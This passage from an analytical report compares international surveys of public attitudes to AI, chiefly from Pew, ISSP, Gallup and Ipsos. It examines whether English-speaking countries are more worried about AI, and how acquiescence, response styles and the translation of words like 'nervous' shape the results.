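Pew repeated the question a year later in more countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and three Pew colleagues, 17 September 2026) reported that awareness of AI was growing, as was concern in some places. One chapter reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

This time the most worried publics were mostly English-speaking. In *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), the Russian news agency АПН listed Australia, where 53% were more concerned than excited, the United States and Brazil (52% each), and Canada (50%). The share had risen since 2025 by 4 points in Australia, 2 in the United States and 5 in Canada. Only Canada's rise is about as large as the margin of error for a difference between two samples of 1,000. Still, Italy and Greece were among the five most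 concerned countries in 2025, and no continental European country is on the new list.

The median across all the countries also rose, from 34% to 37%, but this is weak evidence that attitudes changed. Pew expanded the survey from 25 countries to 37, and adding countries can shift the median even if nobody changes their mind.

According to АПН, concern rose especially sharply among young people in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Poland and Sweden are in continental Europe, where young people had been much less worried than young English speakers. If this trend continues, the gap among under-35s will narrow.

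Awareness also grew, but mostly outside North America. The share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 41% to more than half in Britain and from 38% to 49% in Hungary. In the United States it was 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026.

Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. As TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reported, the median was 46% for fewer jobs and 9% for more, with 25% not sure. Expectations of job losses were much lower in poorer countries. The highest shares expecting fewer jobs in АПН's summary were:

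| Country | Fewer jobs, % |
|---|---|
| Australia | 76 |
| South Korea | 76 |
| United States | 71 |
| Greece | 68 |
| Canada | 61 |
| Britain | 61 |
| France | 60 |

Canada, Britain and France are level, and Greece is closer to the United States than Canada is. The English-speaking countries do not form a group on this question, because Australia and the United States differ from Canada and Britain. The ranking was similar when Pew asked whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. The shares saying it would were highest in South Korea (54%), Australia (52%), the United States (46%), Greece (42%) and Canada (41%).

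Such questions aren't interchangeable, as South Korea's results show. In 2025 South Korea had the smallest share of people mainly concerned about AI, 16%, yet in 2026 its people were as likely as Australians to expect job losses. People can expect AI to destroy jobs and still look forward to the technology, so a country can rank first or last depending on whether pollsters ask about predictions or feelings.

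Only the United States has an earlier result for the jobs question. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the largest rise was among people aged 18 to 29, from 61% to 73%. Among those aged 65 and over, the share rose from 58% to 63%.

### Worry about jobs in 29 countries

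The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a group of research institutes that ask national samples a shared set of questions each year. The 2024 questions were about digital life. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, roughly 1,450 in each.

The jobs question asks how worried people are that machines, computer programmes and AI will take over many human jobs in the next 10 years. The five possible answers range from "very worried" to "not at all worried", with a neutral one in the middle. Like Pew's question, it does not ask people whether they agree with a statement. Bautista and colleagues counted the "very" and "somewhat" worried together.

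On average, 60% of people were worried. The figure was 68% in the United States, 43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines. Greece was also near the top and Lithuania near the bottom. Many countries were close to the middle, and Bautista and colleagues advise against ranking these by small differences. The survey covered three English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada and the United States) and 19 in continental Europe, so the average mostly reflects European countries. The United States was 8 points above it, and Greece was again above it too.

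The other two questions in the report are about particular uses of AI. Across the 29 countries, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car and about half would be uncomfortable being operated on by a robot. Americans were more uneasy than average about the car but close to average on the surgery, which suggests that they don't answer every question about AI more gloomily than others do.

#### What an intraclass correlation of 5–7% means

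Bautista and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers has to do with the country people live in. Their measure is the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Differences between countries accounted for between 5% and 7% of the variation in answers to the three questions, and the rest was between people in the same country. National differences matter more than that small share suggests.

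Suppose two hypothetical countries have 100 respondents each. In one, 70 people are worried, and in the other 50 are. A worried person scores 1 and anyone else scores 0.

- Across both countries 60% are worried, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- The national averages, 0.7 and 0.5, each lie 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01.
- The intraclass correlation is 0.01 / 0.24, or about 4%.

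A 20-point gap between two countries, larger than the gap Ipsos found between its two groups, therefore accounts for 4% of the variation, and the rest is within the countries. Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which measures variation on a different scale. The usual formula for such models puts the between-country share in the same example at about 5%. Their result is what one would expect if a typical country were about 10 points above or below the average, which could be true with or without a real Anglosphere pattern.

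With a percentage this small, you can't reliably guess an individual's opinion from their nationality. Someone guessing whether each of the 200 people is worried would do best to say "worried" every time, and would be right 120 times. Knowing each person's country would not improve that score. Differences within a country can also be larger than differences between groups of countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 47% of British women were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 32% of British men. That 15-point gap is almost twice the gap between the English-speaking and continental averages.

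The national teams also used different survey modes, sample designs and translations, so some of the 5–7% of variance that lies between countries may reflect those differences rather than differences in opinion.

#### Three years of fieldwork

The ISSP's other difficulty is timing, because national teams collected answers to the 2024 module's questions between late 2022 and early 2026. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, near the start of that period.

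Pew's American surveys show that a difference of a few months in timing could change a result substantially. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. By the summer of 2023 it had risen to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. That 14-point rise in eight months is nearly twice the gap between the United States and the ISSP average. Ipsos's waves from that period were too far apart to show when opinion changed.

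Worry about jobs may have followed a different path. The American fieldwork for the ISSP took place in 2024, after the jump, and a country surveyed earlier could look calm only because people there answered before AI was constantly in the news. Timing alone could easily account for a gap of 8 points, but probably not for the 25 points between Finland and the United States. Researchers have access to the data and can check by comparing only countries surveyed in the same year.

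### Gallup's separate questions on each emotion

Gallup, the American polling company, began asking about AI in its World Poll in 2026, in partnership with Microsoft. The study will eventually cover 140 countries, and Gallup published results for the first 37 in September. Gallup tested the questions in advance because a question that is easy in one country may confuse people in another, as Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

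Pew has people choose between concern and excitement, while Gallup asks a separate yes/no question about each emotion, so someone can say yes to both worry and a positive feeling.

Gallup's results look very different from Pew's. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries. In the Pew survey published less than a week earlier, TechSpot noted, Israel was the only country with more people mainly excited than mainly concerned. The two surveys covered different sets of 37 countries, but that is very unlikely to explain such a reversal. In most countries, many people have both feelings. Pew's question puts these people in a middle category, and in most countries more of the remaining people are concerned than excited, while Gallup's question counts both their positive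 and negative feelings.

The results may also depend on who answers. Some of Gallup's results, such as the finding that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, cover only adults who had heard of AI. Median awareness was 81%. Limiting the results to these adults makes little difference in rich countries, where nearly everyone has heard of AI, but in poorer countries it excludes the people least likely to have an opinion about AI or to have used it.

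The United States was one of the three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones, along with Egypt and Palestine. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a report by a senior scientist at Gallup, describes high levels of worry in Western countries alongside the general optimism. In an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Diego-Rosell named the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta as near the top for worry.

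Four of those six are in the Anglosphere, and a fifth, Malta, has English as an official language. The order is close to that in Ipsos's nervousness chart, even though it comes from random samples and a differently worded question. This is the best support for the pattern outside the online panels. The sixth country, the Netherlands, is the exception, ranking in the middle of the continental countries in both Ipsos's and Pew's surveys.

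But Gallup's comparison is incomplete. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results for Germany or France, which are among the less worried countries in Pew's survey, and called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon", not an English-speaking one. Most of the large continental countries are missing, so a list of worried Western countries will include many English-speaking ones because their results were ready first. The results for Germany, France, Italy and Greece are needed to tell whether Gallup's data show a split between English speakers and the continent or only between the West and other regions.

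Diego-Rosell also suggested that some of the negative feeling may not be about AI. Where worry and stress are already common, people may bring that mood to a question about technology, and Gallup cannot separate it from their feelings about AI. This is more of a problem for a question about a single emotion than for Pew's comparative question, because a generally anxious person can report worry without comparing it with another feeling.

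### Ireland in the Eurobarometer

The European Union's survey, the Eurobarometer, should be well suited to comparing European countries. It covers every member state, mostly through face-to-face interviews, with about 1,000 people in most countries. It uses the same interview mode across the union, which removes one of the difficulties in Pew's data. It also covers more continental countries than any of the other surveys, including many that commercial pollsters usually skip.

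It includes hardly any native English speakers, which makes it less useful for this comparison. Since Britain left the EU, Ireland has been the only member state where most people speak English as their first language. Surveys from before Britain's departure include both countries, but they predate ChatGPT and the rise in concern that followed, so they are of little use for measuring the present difference.

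Comparing Ireland with the other 26 EU members can show whether the Irish are unusually worried, but not whether they are worried for the same reasons as Americans or Australians. If worry were unrelated to language and the countries were ranked at random, Ireland would still be among the five most worried countries about a fifth of the time (5 out of 27). A country that isn't English-speaking, such as Greece, would also seem to fit the Anglosphere pattern by this test if it ranked where Ireland does.

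Ireland also represents the Anglosphere imperfectly, because in Ipsos's figures it matches the other English-speaking countries on nervousness but not on excitement. Gallup also places the Irish near the top for worry, so their nervousness does not seem to come from Ipsos's online panel. In a Eurobarometer survey, Ireland would probably fall towards the Anglosphere end of the scale on a question about worry, but could be more optimistic than the European average on one about benefits or excitement.

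## Studies of how nationalities use rating scales

People in some countries may agree with statements more readily than people in others. This habit, called acquiescence, would raise Ipsos's figures for nervousness without affecting Pew's, and could help explain why Ipsos finds the wider gap. Psychologists have studied such habits, known as response styles, since the 1940s.

### How researchers measure a response style

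Disacquiescence, the opposite of acquiescence, is the tendency to disagree with statements regardless of their content. People with an extreme response style favour the end points of a scale, and those with a midpoint style favour the middle.

Researchers can't detect any of these habits from a single answer. A person who strongly agrees that AI makes them nervous may be frightened of AI or may strongly agree with most things. Adding more statements about the dangers of AI wouldn't help, since a frightened person would agree with those too. Researchers therefore ask about largely unrelated topics. Few people feel strongly about both margarine and laundry, for example, so someone who strongly agrees with every statement about both is probably doing so out of habit.

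The Dutch marketing researcher Hester van Herk (2000), in *Equivalence in a Cross-National Context*, her doctoral thesis, calculated two indices from each person's answers:

yes-saying index = share of answers at the top of the scale − share at the bottom

extreme-response index = share of answers at the top of the scale + share at the bottom

Suppose someone rates ten statements from 1 to 5 and ticks 5 four times and 1 once. The yes-saying index is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the extreme-response index is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A midpoint index would be the share of 3s.

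Van Herk acknowledges that the two indices overlap. A person who never ticks 1 gets the same score on both. Van Herk's yes-saying index ignores mild agreement, so it rises when someone moves from 4 to 5, although Ipsos would count both answers as agreement. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) defines acquiescence as the proportion of positive answers, which is closer to the percentage agreeing that pollsters publish.

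The other method uses pairs of opposite statements. Take a questionnaire with five favourable and five unfavourable statements about AI:

attitude score = favourable statements accepted + unfavourable statements rejected

acquiescence score = favourable statements accepted + unfavourable statements accepted

A consistent optimist scores 10 for attitude and 5 for acquiescence, a consistent pessimist scores 0 and 5, and someone who says yes to everything scores 5 and 10. The method separates habit from opinion well only if the statements are opposites, and van Herk points out that many statements have no logical opposite. Being excited about AI is not the opposite of being nervous about it, which becomes a problem later in this section.

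Counting extreme answers also assumes that every statement reveals the habit equally well. De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, instead used a statistical model that allows some statements to reveal extreme responding better than others, and allows this to differ between countries. They tested it on 12,506 consumers in 26 countries and found that they needed both refinements to describe the data adequately.

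### Southern and north-western Europe

Van Herk had three sets of market research from Unilever and Philips, covering more than 6,500 people between 1988 and 1996. Women answered questions about cooking in Greece, Italy and France, and about laundry in those countries and in Germany, Britain and Spain. Men answered questions about shaving in all six countries except Greece.

One of her tests used 75 statements with five-point scales. She set aside the 1s and 5s, averaged the remaining answers to each statement, and grouped statements with similar averages. If people everywhere used the scale the same way, statements in the same group should get about the same share of 5s in each country. The share of 5s averaged 23% across the six countries but varied widely.

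| Country | Share of answers at the top of the scale, % |
|---|---|
| Greece | 36 |
| Italy | 29 |
| Spain | 24 |
| France | 19 |
| Britain | 17 |
| Germany | 15 |

Greeks had the highest scores on both indices in almost every comparison, followed by Italians and Spaniards. Britain, France and Germany had lower scores and did not differ consistently from one another. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004), in *Response Styles in Rating Scales*, likewise concluded that, among these six countries, yes-saying and extreme responding are both more common in the Mediterranean countries than in the north-western ones.

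Some of the differences reflect real opinions. British women had the lowest yes-saying index on laundry, −0.09 compared with 0.36 in Greece, because they strongly rejected statements such as one about the satisfaction of doing the family's washing. French women gave high ratings to butter and margarine for spreading on bread, and about 87% of the French population used some product for that, compared with 48% of Italians. Nationality accounted for an average of about 7% of the variation in yes-saying between individuals, ranging from 1% to 27% depending on the statements.

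Van Herk also analysed the shaving survey by region, allowing for age, education and income. On an index of yes-saying from −1 to 1, Italian regions scored 0.15 above British ones, Spanish regions 0.10 above and French regions 0.06 above, while German regions were level with British ones. Older men said yes more, and a fifty-year difference in age mattered about as much as being Italian instead of British. Men with more education or higher income said yes less, so two panels with different mixes of ages and schooling could differ in yes-saying even if their countries did not.

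These surveys are about 30 years old, and none covered a general population. But they asked Britons and continental Europeans the same questions, and show no sign that Britons agree more readily. They suggest that correcting for response style would widen the gap in nervousness about AI between Britain and southern Europe, because Italians and Spaniards tend to agree more than Britons with statements in general but agree less that AI makes them nervous.

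### Wider comparisons

Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied five response habits in large representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. One was noncontingent responding, which means answering carelessly or at random. Their main finding was that acquiescence distorts an average most when all the statements in a questionnaire point the same way, and cancels out when half of them point the other way. Extreme responding matters more as the average answer moves away from the middle of the scale, because more people are then on one side and the habit pushes their answers towards that end.

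They also showed that response styles can make two attitudes seem more or less closely related than they are. This problem can affect Ipsos's three statements about nervousness, excitement and benefits, because people who tend to agree with any statement make worry and enthusiasm look less opposed.

The most useful study for national comparisons is a 26-country one that the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing published in 2006 and summarised in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017). People in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America, with France in between. Poles and Russians disagreed often and rarely chose the midpoint. Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and the most midpoint answers of all 26 countries. Japan's 29% for nervousness in Ipsos's 2025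 survey, and its large share of undecided people the year before, therefore look like weaker evidence that people there are calm about AI.

In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 37% of Poles said AI made them nervous, the lowest share among the nine continental countries. If Poles tend to disagree with survey statements, that may explain some of the low figure. But that tendency would also have lowered the share who said AI made them excited, which was 44%, higher than in any English-speaking country.

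#### The link to national culture

Several researchers have tried to predict response styles from the scores that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede gave to national cultures. One score, power distance, measures how far people accept unequal power. Krautz and Hoffmann (2019), in *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, compared about 236,000 people in 30 countries and found that power distance explained acquiescence best.

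Studies disagree about whether acquiescence is higher or lower in countries with high power distance. Harzing found it higher, but other researchers, who analysed questionnaires from about 18,000 employees in 19 countries, found it lower. They also found less acquiescence in individualist countries. Their sample included Britain and Australia but not the United States. All three are at the top of Hofstede's individualism ranking, so this finding about individualism gives no reason to expect English speakers to be especially inclined to agree with survey statements.

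*Response Styles in Factual Items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) found that response styles were weaker in more developed countries. This also suggests that response styles would differ between India and Germany, but little between Germany and the United States.

Direct comparisons of Americans with Europeans are rare. Most of the American studies in van Herk's review compared students in the United States with students in East Asia, and found that the Americans gave higher ratings than Japanese and Taiwanese students and more extreme ratings than Korean students. Other studies found more yes-saying among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans. These studies don't show how Americans' use of rating scales compares with that of Germans or the French.

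#### Answering in English

Researchers sometimes give everyone an English questionnaire because translation can be slow and expensive, as Harzing notes in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (2006). Harzing found that people answering in English as a foreign language chose the middle of the scale more often, while those answering in their native language chose the ends more often. Among people answering in English as a foreign language, those with better English gave more extreme answers. People who aren't sure what a sentence means may well prefer a middle answer.

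Countries look more alike when people answer a survey in a language other than their own. *Language effects in international mail surveys* (Harzing, 2018) describes a comparison of 24 countries in which national differences were larger with native-language questionnaires on 64 of the 68 questions.

The finding matters more for countries such as India and Singapore, if pollsters question people there in English, than for a comparison of Britain with Germany, where most people answer in their own language.

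### Whether a style is an error

Baumgartner and Steenkamp call response styles "a source of contamination", but the psychologist Peter Smith argued in 2004 that acquiescence is better understood as part of how a culture communicates. In some places, people show warmth or respect by agreeing, and "strongly agree" may be the ordinary way to express mild approval.

Even on Smith's view, a reader can't compare the published percentages at face value, because two people with the same opinion could give different answers if one comes from a more emphatic culture. Researchers disagree about how to deal with this. Those who regard response style as contamination will try to remove it, usually by standardising, for example by subtracting each person's average answer from all their answers. Harzing and colleagues warn that this may also remove real differences. If a survey asks only about things that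 worry people, someone with many genuine worries has a high average, and after standardising will look much like someone with few.

Smith compared acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, in six large cross-cultural studies. Harzing and colleagues report that countries' levels of acquiescence were similar from one study to another, which fits the idea of a lasting cultural trait. The exceptions came from the GLOBE study of culture and leadership. Some of its questions offered a choice between opposing words, such as "tough" and "tender", and on these the usual pattern largely disappeared. People therefore seem to show the trait mainly on questions that ask whether they agree.

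He and van de Vijver found response styles in answers to factual questions from an international survey of adults' skills, where there should be less opinion to express. This is evidence against treating style purely as a way of expressing opinions. Van Herk considered a substantial part of the differences in her data to be bias, but could not say how much.

The mixture seems the most likely explanation, though the dispute matters more for some comparisons of attitudes to AI than for others. Britain and Germany differ little in response style in the European studies, so a reader can compare them without settling the dispute, but a comparison of Thailand with Germany depends heavily on which side is right.

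### Which habits can change a percentage agreeing

Extreme responding cannot produce the gap in Ipsos's published figures, because Ipsos combines "strongly" and "somewhat" agree. Extreme responding would matter in a poll that reported only the share who were "very worried".

Midpoint responding can be ruled out for the Ipsos figures too, because the scale has no middle answer and the two groups of countries had almost equal shares of undecided people. Pew's poll does have a middle answer, and a national tendency to choose it would make both concern and excitement look less common. But the gap in Pew's results remains among people who chose a side.

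That leaves acquiescence, which adds directly to the percentage agreeing.

### Splitting the Ipsos gap

Suppose the percentage agreeing with a statement is the share of people who really hold the view plus a common tendency to agree, *a*, that is the same for every statement. Suppose also that English speakers are less excited about AI than continental Europeans by exactly as much as they are more nervous. Then, for the difference between the two groups of countries:

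gap on "nervous" = attitude gap + *a*

gap on "excited" = −attitude gap + *a*

In Ipsos's 2026 survey, the average for the six English-speaking countries was 17.6 points higher on "nervous" and 5.1 points lower on "excited" than the average for nine continental countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden). Adding the two equations gives 2*a* = 12.5, so *a* is about 6 points. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives an attitude gap of about 11 points.

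On these assumptions, a little over a third of the nervousness gap comes from a greater readiness to agree, and the rest from a difference in attitude. The same calculation gives similar results for the earlier waves, with *a* between 6 and 7.5 points and the attitude gap between 9 and 10.5.

One result holds even if the two attitude gaps are not equal. Because *a* raises agreement with both statements by the same amount, subtracting one gap from the other removes it, and the real differences in nervousness and excitement must add up to 22.7 points. Acquiescence could change only how those points are split between the two emotions. If it accounted for the entire 17.6-point gap in nervousness, for example, English speakers would really have to be 22.7 points less excited than continental Europeans.

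The tendency to agree may not add the same number of points to every statement. It can only change the answers of people who would otherwise have rejected a statement, and in English-speaking countries more people reject "excited" than "nervous". If instead a fixed proportion of the people who would not otherwise have agreed say yes anyway, and only in the English-speaking countries, that proportion would have to be about 11% to fit the figures. The attitude gap would then be slightly larger, at 13 points.

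### People who feel both emotions

The calculation has a bigger weakness. Someone who is both nervous and excited about AI agrees with both statements and so looks exactly like a yes-sayer. Here are two invented countries in which everyone answers sincerely:

| | Nervous only, % | Excited only, % | Both, % | Neither, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 45 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Country B | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 |

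In Country A, 60% of people are nervous and 35% are excited. In Country B, 45% are nervous and 40% are excited. The formula gives a 5-point difference in the tendency to agree and a 10-point difference in attitudes, although nobody in either country agrees regardless of the question. The 5 points come entirely from the larger share of people in Country A who have mixed feelings.

In Ipsos's 2026 survey, the percentages of respondents who were nervous and excited about AI add up to 142% in India and 138% in Thailand, so at least 42% of respondents in India and 38% in Thailand agreed with both statements.

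Under the formula, the tendency to agree is about 28 points higher in India and about 26 points higher in Thailand than in the nine continental countries. People in both countries also come out about 12 points less worried than continental Europeans, although the published figures show them as more nervous.

Some of this is probably yes-saying, which should be more common in poorer countries, going by He and van de Vijver's result. But 26 points is a lot to attribute to a habit of agreeing. Such a habit should also be fairly stable, whereas the share of Indians who said they were nervous rose from 51% in 2024 to 63% in 2026. Many people in both countries may well expect AI to bring them opportunities and also fear what it will do.

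If so, the 6 points in the English-speaking countries could also reflect mixed feelings. In Pew's 2025 survey, about the same share of people in both groups of countries said they were equally concerned and excited, which gives no sign that mixed feelings are more common among English speakers. This is only a rough check, since people who feel little of either also choose "equally".

### The split country by country

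The table below shows the formula's result for each country, in percentage points, and how it compares with the average of the nine continental countries. A positive figure in the last column means the country is warier of AI than that average.

| Country | Tendency to agree | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | +3 | +17 |
| Great Britain | +2 | +13 |
| United States | +5 | +12 |
| Australia | +8 | +12 |
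| New Zealand | +9 | +9 |
| Sweden | +3 | +7 |
| Ireland | +10 | +6 |
| France | −2 | +4 |
| Netherlands | −3 | +3 |
| Belgium | −2 | +1 |
| Hungary | +3 | 0 |
| Spain | +6 | −1 |
| Germany | −4 | −2 |
| Italy | +3 | −5 |
| Poland | −3 | −7 |

In the middle column, Spain and Italy are above Britain and France, and Germany is lowest, much as in van Herk's older surveys. This is some reason to think the formula picks up real differences in style, although five countries are too few to prove it.

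After the correction, five of the six English-speaking countries are still warier than every continental one, and only Ireland drops below Sweden. The tendency to agree accounts for 6 to 7 of the 21 points separating British from German nervousness, mostly because Germans agree so little, and the other 14 or 15 reflect attitude. Britain and Italy hardly differ in the tendency to agree, so the full 17-point gap between them remains.

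The correction is largest for Ireland, New Zealand and Australia, for which van Herk had no data. Acquiescence could explain why people there report both high nervousness and more excitement than people in Britain or Canada. Real enthusiasm could also explain this, and excitement in Ireland has been rising since 2023.

The formula also assumes that any distortion affects both statements equally, but a translation problem may affect only one. If the continental translations of "nervous" are stronger than the English word, fewer people on the continent will agree with that statement, while their answers about excitement stay the same. The formula would then count half of this effect as a tendency to agree and half as attitude. An attitude gap of only 5 points and a translation effect of 12.5 points on "nervous" would reproduce the two Ipsos gaps exactly, without any yes-saying.

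## Evidence on translation: the words of the question and of the answers

Subtracting one answer from another can cancel out a respondent's habit of agreeing, because the habit affects every statement in a questionnaire. It doesn't remove the effect of a badly chosen word, which changes only the answers to the statement that contains it.

### What subtraction leaves behind

Let *t* be the points that an over-strong continental word for "nervous" adds to the gap between the two groups. The equations from the previous section, with *a* for English speakers' greater readiness to agree, become:

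gap on "nervous" = attitude gap + *a* + *t*

gap on "excited" = −attitude gap + *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *a* and leaves twice the attitude gap plus *t*. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, comparing the six English-speaking countries with nine continental ones (Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden) gives a result of 22.7 points. With no translation error, the attitude gap is about 11 points. An error of 5 points would lower it to about 9, and an error of 10 points to about 6.

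"Excited" also has to be translated. If the continental words for both emotions were too strong by the same amount, English speakers would agree with both statements more often than continental respondents, and the formula would count the difference as acquiescence even if English speakers were no more inclined to say yes. The 6 points it assigned to acquiescence could therefore come from vocabulary.

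### The words Ipsos used

Ipsos (2026) published part of its German questionnaire with a press release. Its Spanish, Italian and French wording appears in reports and slides: the Spanish edition of the 2026 AI Monitor (Ipsos, 2026), *Opinione degli italiani sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Ipsos, 2024) and *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (Ipsos, 2024).

| Language | "make me nervous" | "make me excited" | Where the words appear |
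|---|---|---|---|
| German | machen mich nervös | begeistern mich | Questionnaire, 2026 |
| Spanish | me ponen nervioso | me entusiasman | Report, 2026 |
| Italian | mi rendono nervoso | mi entusiasmano | Slides, 2024 |
| French | me mettent mal à l'aise | m'enthousiasment | Slides, 2024 |

Only the German wording is certain to come from a questionnaire. In the other languages, Ipsos staff may have reworded the statements for their slides. The Spanish edition also links to Ipsos's Chilean website, so people in Spain may have read different wording.

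The English word "nervous" can describe anything from jitters before an exam to calm unease about the future. Corresponding words in other languages differ in meaning. Italian dictionaries list "irritable" among the meanings of *nervoso*, and an Italian who says that something makes them *nervoso* often means that it annoys them. Someone in Italy who lies awake over what AI will do to their job could sincerely deny that AI makes them *nervoso*. The German *nervös* is closer to the English word, but it suggests restlessness more than worry. The French *mal à l'aise* ("ill at ease") doesn't refer to nerves and expresses mild discomfort.

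Polish may have the same problem as Italian. When the Polish polling institute CBOS (2026) asks people what they feel, one answer groups *zdenerwowanie*, the everyday noun for nervousness, with irritation and impatience, while a separate answer covers fear, unease and worry. Ipsos may have used a different word in Poland, but none of these reports gives the Polish or Dutch wording.

The words for "excited" differ as well. *Begeistern*, *entusiasmar* and *enthousiasmer* all mean to fill someone with enthusiasm, which is stronger than calling a product exciting, at least as English speakers now use the word. Ipsos's Spanish edition translates "excited" in two ways, as *entusiasman* in the survey statement and *emocionados* in the introduction. The Japanese summary from Ipsos (2024) uses ワクワク, a word for eager anticipation, for "excited" and 不安, which means unease or anxiety, for "nervous".

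Examining a survey's vocabulary can identify a word that may distort the answers, but it can't show by how many points. Measuring the effect requires comparing those answers with answers to a question that avoids the word.

### The same countries asked about fear

Ipsos asked such a question in late 2024 in a separate online survey for the Entretiens de Royaumont, a French conference. The survey covered 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in each of 11 countries. As in the AI Monitor, people rated their agreement with statements, including that they were afraid (*j'ai peur*) of AI's impact on the world, that they were afraid of its impact on themselves and their families, and that they had confidence in the opportunities AI will bring.

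Six of the 11 countries are relevant to the comparison. The table shows the percentage who agreed in each, next to the percentage from the AI Monitor of spring 2024.

| Country | Nervous (spring) | Afraid for the world (late 2024) | Afraid for self and family (late 2024) | Excited (spring) | Confident (late 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 65 | 53 | 34 | 59 |
| Great Britain | 64 | 69 | 52 | 38 | 54 |
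| **Mean of these two** | **64** | **67** | **53** | **36** | **57** |
| France | 49 | 73 | 56 | 39 | 48 |
| Germany | 44 | 62 | 50 | 46 | 62 |
| Italy | 43 | 66 | 55 | 49 | 69 |
| Poland | 37 | 70 | 59 | 44 | 74 |
| **Mean of these four** | **43** | **68** | **55** | **45** | **63** |

The 21-point gap on nervousness disappears when the statement is about fear. The gap is similar on the two positive statements, with Americans and Britons 8 or 9 points less excited and about 7 points less confident. If English speakers were gloomier about AI in general, there should be a gap on both negative statements. A problem specific to the word "nervous" would produce the pattern in the table.

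The fear survey also gives no sign that English speakers agree more readily. By the formula from the previous section, the tendency to agree is 6 points higher in the United States and Britain than in the four continental countries in the AI Monitor, but 4 points lower in the fear survey. A lasting national habit should not change direction within a year. In the two English-speaking countries, 79% agreed with a neutral statement, that nobody can really say what impact AI will have, compared with 81% in the four continental ones.

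The difference could have other causes. The AI Monitor's questions are about products and services, while the fear survey's are about consequences for the world, which may worry people who are relaxed about the products. The fear survey also offered no "not sure" answer, but this matters little, since the nervousness gap in the AI Monitor is still 21 points among people who gave an opinion. French speakers use *j'ai peur* for mild misgivings as well as for terror, which makes it hard to translate and could partly explain why France ranks highest. Since the client was French, Ipsos probably wrote the statements in French and translated them into English, so this time the English speakers may have read the less natural wording.

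### Italy and Poland in two surveys

Comparing Pew's results with Ipsos's is another way to look for a badly translated word. Many people with mixed feelings count as nervous in Ipsos's survey but not as mainly concerned in Pew's, so the share who are nervous should be higher than the share who are mainly concerned in almost every country.

In 2025, 12 English-speaking and continental countries were in both the Ipsos and Pew Research Center surveys. In ten of them, the share who were nervous about AI (Ipsos) was 12 to 24 points higher than the share who were more concerned than excited (Pew). The gap was 3 points in Poland, where 40% were nervous and 37% more concerned than excited. In Italy 44% were nervous and 50% more concerned than excited, although the second category is stricter.

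Italy and Poland are the two countries where the word for nervousness leans towards irritation. The earlier explanation for Italy, that Ipsos's panel contains too many keen internet users, may still be partly right. But the fear survey also recruited Italians online and excluded everyone over 65, and 66% of its Italian respondents were afraid for the world, so online recruitment does not by itself produce a panel untroubled by AI.

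The other ten countries are evidence against a general translation error. The average difference between the Ipsos and Pew figures is 18 points in the four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and the same in the six continental ones (France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). If the words for "nervous" in the continental countries were much too strong, the Ipsos figures should be closer to Pew's there than in the English-speaking countries. This check would miss an error that affected "concerned" equally, and ruling that out would require comparing Pew's translations. Translation also matters differently in Pew's question, because people weigh two emotion words against each other. A word for "excited" that is too strong would push people towards concern or the middle answer.

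A rough correction for the suspect results in Italy and Poland is to add 18 points to Pew's figures, which would put nervousness at 68% and 55%. The average for the nine continental countries in Ipsos's 2025 survey would then rise from 49% to 54%, and the gap with the English-speaking countries would shrink from 15 points to about 10. This correction is probably too large for Italy, since it would make Italians more nervous than Australians.

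So a mistranslation of "nervous" could plausibly account for about a third of the Ipsos gap. The fear survey suggests a larger share, but it changed the subject of the statement as well as the emotion. The translation of emotion words cannot explain YouGov's results on benefits, which involved no such words.

### The words of the answers

Translators also have to find equivalents for "strongly agree" and "somewhat disagree". In her 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Nebraska, Ana Villar studied how changes to the labels of agreement scales in translation affect people's answers.

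The Ipsos questionnaire shows how the German labels differ from the English ones.

| English label | German label | Literal meaning of the German |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | Stimme voll und ganz zu | Agree fully and completely |
| Somewhat agree | Stimme eher zu | Tend to agree |
| Somewhat disagree | Stimme eher nicht zu | Tend not to agree |
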